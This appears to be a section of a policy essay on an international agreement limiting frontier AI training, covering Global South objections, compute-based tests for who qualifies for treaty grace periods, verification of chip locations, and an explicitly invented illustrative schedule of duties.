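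Malaysia's foreign minister said that the Global South could not become a destination for data centres while others made the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He did not want poorer countries to give up their water, energy and land while most of the profit went elsewhere. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Belize said national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crossed every border.

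In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, governments ask for influence, technology, skills and affordable access. None asks for a later deadline, though no treaty was under negotiation, so there was no deadline to postpone. Still, their statements suggest that extra time would not address their main complaint.

### Researchers and campaigners in the Global South

The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation established by developing countries, partly blames the exclusion on the large number of AI summits. In a May 2026 policy brief, it argues that overlapping meetings and conflicting rules have pushed aside the priorities of many developing countries. It wants the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to bring these efforts together. It also praises the February AI summit in New Delhi, whose declaration 92 countries had signed by March. The declaration deals mainly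 with sharing AI's benefits, so we can infer little from it about how many of the signatories would accept a limit.

Campaigners from the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance took a harder line in July, arguing in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy. They said that American and Chinese companies controlled more than 90 percent of AI data-centre capacity while communities in the South supplied labour, minerals, energy and water. They asked governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to AI and to invest in public computing power.

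That principle could support lighter duties for poorer countries, as it did in the climate convention. But the campaigners also want to hold powerful companies accountable, and an exemption that let one of them train a dangerous model in a poor country would undermine that aim. Differentiation would serve the campaigners better if it placed heavier duties on the leading companies and their home governments.

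### Poorer countries also bear the risk

Supporters of a limit can reply that a catastrophe would also harm countries without frontier models. Dar himself said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI. Poorer countries may also be less able to recover. The UN's technology envoy said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. About 25 countries are low-income, so most of them have no such team.

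Poorer countries might also lose more from delay. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over the next decade under the right conditions. Suppose a limit on frontier training cost the region a quarter of that gain, or 1 percent of output. If a catastrophe would halve output, the limit would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of one by more than 2 percentage points:

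1% ÷ 50% = 2%

The quarter and the 50 percent are invented. A quarter is probably too high, because the region can get much of the benefit from existing models if it has electricity, internet connections and trained people. The calculation also leaves out deaths, and counting them would make the limit more attractive. A government that agreed with Nigeria's speech might think the risk is far below 2 percent and refuse the limit, while one that shared Dar's concern might accept it.

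A large enough shared risk is a good argument for having a limit, but it does not entitle the leading countries to set that limit for everyone else. Pakistan could accept every technical provision in the draft by Scher and colleagues and still reasonably call it gatekeeping, because the United States and China would initially control all amendments.

### Whom a limit would slow

A limit on very large training runs would at first affect the leading companies most, because few others can afford such runs. Companies below the limit could keep improving while those above it had to stop making larger models.

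This reply works only if the limit is high. Suppose an Indian company trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $8 million, which many developing countries could afford. The run would be far below a limit of 10²⁶ but six times the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Jaishankar's objection would be justified under their draft, because the American company would keep its existing large model while the Indian company could not build even a much smaller one.

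Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". This is some further evidence that a limit would not mainly protect the American lead, because the American government might be expected to support one that did. However, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments at the same Security Council session to cooperate in managing AI. They may sincerely fear the technology, but large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors find expensive. A limit that slows the United States could still protect its largest companies from newcomers.

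### Whether promised access would arrive

A treaty could compensate poorer countries for accepting limits by giving them access to AI. This exchange is central to Stauffacher's plan. At Bridgetown, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, and also urged support for keeping frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither proposal was conditional on the other.

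Funding has been slow to arrive. The UN's advisory body recommended a global AI fund in 2024, and Guterres asked for $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026. By the Bridgetown summit in November, the fund was still a proposal, and Guterres was about to leave office. Wealthy countries did put a similar sum into the ozone treaty's fund, but it took them about two decades.

Three billion dollars would help but would not close the gap. A third of it, spent on renting chips at $2 per H100-hour, would pay for about 57,000 H100s for one year, or roughly 1,300 for each of the 43 LDCs. With 1,300 chips, a country could adapt the 400-billion-weight model described earlier to a local language in under seven hours. But the treaty's limits would still apply after the year of funded computing ended.

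The form of access also matters, because a company can cut off a country that uses its model over the internet, and the government that regulates the company can order it to do so. Access is more secure when the chips are inside the country, but the country can also use them to train models, much as India used a research reactor to produce plutonium for a bomb. Shared regional computing centres are a reasonable compromise if several governments control them and inspectors can see large training runs.

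A treaty that banned the release of stronger open-weight models would remove the most reliable form of access to AI that poorer countries have. Promising them a hosted model instead would be a poor deal unless the supplier guaranteed the price and length of service and could not withdraw it for unrelated political reasons.

Negotiators could make the promise more credible by collecting the money before the limits take effect and giving recipients half the votes on how to spend it, as in the ozone fund. They could also let poorer countries postpone costly duties, such as running a testing laboratory, if donors don't pay. The limit on dangerous training should stay in force even then, because a model trained in Argentina or Malaysia would be just as dangerous if the United States or the European Union paid late.

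## Who would qualify for a grace period in an AI agreement, and when it would end

If an AI agreement lets poorer countries postpone costly duties such as running a testing laboratory, negotiators must decide which countries qualify and when the delay ends. No single test measures both whether a country needs more time and how much harm a delay could do. Income and level of development indicate the need, and the country's chips and models indicate the potential harm.

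### Income, LDC status and self-declaration

Income is the easiest test to apply. On 1 July each year, the World Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by average national income per person in the previous year. A treaty could give extra time to the two lowest-income groups.

The classes depend on national statistics, however, so a revision can move a country into a different class without any change in its ability to inspect data centres. Jordan's income rose from $4,430 to $5,260 per person in the 2026 update, well past the upper-middle-income line of $4,636, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank*. This was largely because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, which on its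 own raises income per person by 13 percent.

A government that wanted to keep its grace period could put off publishing a revision like Jordan's, though nothing suggests that Jordan or Togo manipulated its figures. Some countries have no income classification. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2025) explains that Venezuela has had none since fiscal year 2021 for lack of data, and that Ethiopia was temporarily unclassified in July 2025. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, perhaps using the country's last known classification for two years.

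LDC status is harder to manipulate because UN experts assess it and leaving the list takes at least six years. Governments can still lobby to stay on the list, as Bangladesh did. Both tests also overlook small countries that are not especially poor. UNCTAD warns that smaller countries may lack the institutions and economic strength to regulate large AI companies. This could be true of Barbados, even though it is a high-income country.

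The WTO lets states declare themselves developing countries. This method requires no data, but it leaves other parties with nothing to verify, so any state could claim the grace period, even one with a frontier AI laboratory. The agreement could let other parties object, but then the strongest bargainers would probably get the best terms, as they did in the Kigali negotiations.

### Where the chips are

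Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate the shares since 2022 at 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 percent if slow and fast chips count equally, so a treaty should measure performance rather than count chips.

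An earlier Epoch AI survey covered only known clusters. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of those clusters' computing performance and China had 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's cluster figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders know little about the country's computing infrastructure.

Counting data centres would be a poor substitute for counting chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, while *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists 64 in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. Most data centres run ordinary websites and business software, and a campus with 100,000 AI chips counts as only one data centre.

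The location of chips also does not show who controls them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI clusters remotely, and according to Epoch AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it abroad.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar mismatches across the industry. They linked nine positions in the AI supply chain to Swiss companies but only one to Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they linked one position to its companies and four to its territory. They caution that neither kind of link proves that a government has control. For a test based on chips, location is still a better criterion than company nationality, because the host government can send inspectors and cut off the electricity.

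Verification is easiest for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find facilities using more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. It reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so inspectors with access to sales and electricity records should do better.

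Customs totals are too imprecise to classify countries near the threshold. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Errors of that size matter little for China, which is far above any likely threshold, but they could change whether a small country qualifies.

A government could also spread chips among small buildings, so the test should add up every chip in the country. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in ways to check where chips are. These methods could reveal that someone had moved a declared chip, but not who was renting it.

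### Where the models come from

A test based on the large AI models a country has developed would track the danger more directly. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and assigns each model to the country of the main organisation behind it. A laboratory could therefore keep a model off its country's record by letting a foreign partner lead the project.

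A chart by Poleg, based on another Epoch AI database, instead divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved, so four countries could share a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each stay below a limit of 10²⁵. Both methods also miss secret models, and neither identifies a country until its developers have trained a model. Regulators could check the developers' own records, but a country still in its grace period for licensing might have nobody to check them.

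Counting models that a country merely hosts would disqualify nearly every country from a grace period, because sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold an open-weight model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A hosting test makes sense only for closed frontier models, whose weights someone might want to steal.

### Four invented states

The table describes four invented states. The Gulf-type state rents its chips to foreign companies, one of which has trained a frontier model there. A foreign company leases land in the fourth state and opened a data centre there last month.

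| | Poor state | Populous state | Gulf-type state | Leasing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 million | 300 million | 3 million | 2 million |
| Income per person | $900 | $4,000 | $45,000 | $1,000 |
| LDC | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Computing power, in H100s | 0 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| H100s per million people | 0 | 500 | 67,000 | 50,000 |
| Largest model by its own companies | None | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
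| Largest model trained on its territory | None | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None yet |

The Gulf-type state is close to reality. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

The leasing state is more speculative. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that countries in the Global South could host large data centres because they generally have more space at lower cost. Cheap power or light regulation would attract developers more than cheap land, which would save them little. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At the same cost per megawatt, the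 leasing state's 150-megawatt site would cost about $6 billion, three times the country's annual income.

The next table shows which states would qualify for a delay under each test. The numerical thresholds are also invented.

| Condition for a delay | Poor state | Populous state | Gulf-type state | Leasing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or lower-middle income | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LDC status | Yes | No | No | Yes |
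| Self-declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under 1,000 H100s per million people | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Under 10,000 H100s in total | Yes | No | No | No |
| No model above 10²⁵ FLOP by its own companies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No model above 10²⁵ FLOP trained on its territory | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The poor state qualifies under every test, but the results for the other three states vary by test. The leasing state qualifies under both the income test and LDC status, although its data centre could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. It also qualifies under both model tests, because its tenant has not trained anything yet. Only the limit on total chips excludes all three states that could host a very large run.

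The per-person test excludes the leasing state but admits the populous one. A limit of 1,000 H100s per million people is about half the current world average, yet it would let the populous state have 300,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. A country of one million people could have only 1,000, which would need nearly eight years to perform the same amount of computation.

The ozone treaty could use a per-person test with less risk, because a kilogram of CFCs does the same damage whoever releases it, and the damage adds up gradually. With AI, a hundred countries with 1,000 unconnected chips each are less dangerous than one country with 100,000 in a single cluster. A per-person average would hide that cluster if the country's population were large enough. The largest clusters are also growing quickly, with the record for computing power in one data centre doubling every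 seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Ending the delay

A fixed end date is easy to verify and gives governments time to prepare. Finke, assessing when to relax limits on AI, rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy, because the date may arrive before or after the risk has changed. A grace period has the same problem, since five years might be too short for the poor state to set up a laboratory and far too long for the leasing state.

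An automatic trigger would end a country's grace period when the country reached a set threshold, such as 10,000 H100s, and its allies could not vote to extend it. But a trigger leaves no room for special circumstances, and it gives governments a reason to stay just below the threshold or hide any chips above it.

A vote on ending a grace period lets parties consider why a country is behind, but it gives governments time to lobby. A periodic review by experts would be less political, though it requires information from the country under review. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted new emission targets by September 2025, though the targets were due in February. If experts could not end a grace period without a report from the country, its government could keep the grace period by not reporting. The ozone treaty's parties partly solved this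 problem by tying special status to reporting.

The speed of data centre construction is a greater problem for votes and reviews. Besides the four-month record for building a frontier data centre, Finke cites 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for large sites. A treaty has to allow for the fastest cases, because a developer trying to avoid its rules would probably hurry.

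The table shows how long a data centre could operate before the next scheduled check if a company started building it the day after the previous one.

| Interval between checks | Built in 4 months | Built in 12 months | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, if built in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | None | 8 |
| 3 years | 32 months | 24 months | 33 |
| 5 years | 56 months | 48 months | 58 |

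Yearly reports that covered sites under construction would catch the slower project but miss the faster one for eight months. Parties should therefore report a large data centre when a company orders its chips or contracts for its power. They should use periodic reviews only for matters that change more slowly, such as whether a testing office has enough staff.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an invented illustration. It gives states more time based on need, measured by income and LDC status, unless their chips or models would make a delay unsafe. The first column of dates applies to any state that has computing power equivalent to at least 10,000 H100s or whose companies have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column applies to LDCs and low-income states below both thresholds.

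| Duty | States above either threshold | Other states | LDCs and low-income states below both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP | At once | At once | At once |
| Name an emergency contact | At once | At once | At once |
| Declare AI chips, large rental customers and planned data centres | At once | At once | At once |
| Report all serious incidents | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
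| License data centres and developers | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| Test models in a national or shared laboratory | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |

All parties would update their chip declarations every three months, and a state with no AI chips would enter zero. If a state were more than 60 days late, it would lose its later dates until it filed. After five years, the parties could extend a country's delay once, by up to two years, if independent experts found that it still needed help. The five-year and two-year periods come from Finke's recommendation that an agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension.

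A country would lose its special status as soon as a company signed a contract that would bring the country's total to 10,000 H100s, or one of its developers planned a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could not switch on the additional chips or start the run until national or borrowed inspectors were ready. Separate agreements with each country could set out the details of inspections. Scher and colleagues suggest this for their own draft, which is also illustrative, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked that way.

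The populous and Gulf-type states would get no special delay, while the poor state would get up to five years. If the leasing state joined before its tenant arrived, it would start with the same dates as the poor state. If the tenant then signed a contract for 100,000 H100s in month 14, the state would lose its delay that day. The data centre could open in month 18 at the earliest, which would leave four months to bring in inspectors. A fee of 0.1 percent of the construction cost would raise about $6 million, enough to run the $3 million-a-year office in the earlier example for two years.

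### Where the schedule could fail

The leasing state would still be in a weak position to supervise a company whose data centre cost three times the country's annual income and whose rent it might depend on. Borrowed inspectors could find a violation, but the government would have to be willing to switch off the power. The prospect of losing the grace period could also lead poor countries to refuse useful data centres or conceal them.

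Companies could exploit the threshold. A country could host a site with 9,900 H100s without losing its special status, and that site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 292 days. A developer might also link ten such sites in neighbouring countries and use all 99,000 H100s for one training run. Regulators would have to add up each owner's and customer's chips across borders, which would require several inexperienced governments to share records.

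The threshold of 10,000 H100s would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, 1,250 H100s could do the same work after two years. A threshold lowered to match would cover sites as small as around 2 megawatts, which satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the relevant sites get smaller, the search for hidden chips will fail before other controls do.

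A fixed trigger would cover more and more ordinary computing as sales of AI computing power grow. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that these sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s might soon be ordinary for a national cloud service. Regulators would then have to choose between a low trigger that covers many harmless sites and a higher one that misses some dangerous ones.

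The populous state would have the best reason to reject the whole arrangement. It has 500 H100s per million people, while the United States has roughly 36,000 per million, yet both would have to meet the same deadlines. Shared deadlines are defensible as a safety rule, because the populous state can already train large models. But they give it no reason to join, so it would probably want money or chips in return, as China would.
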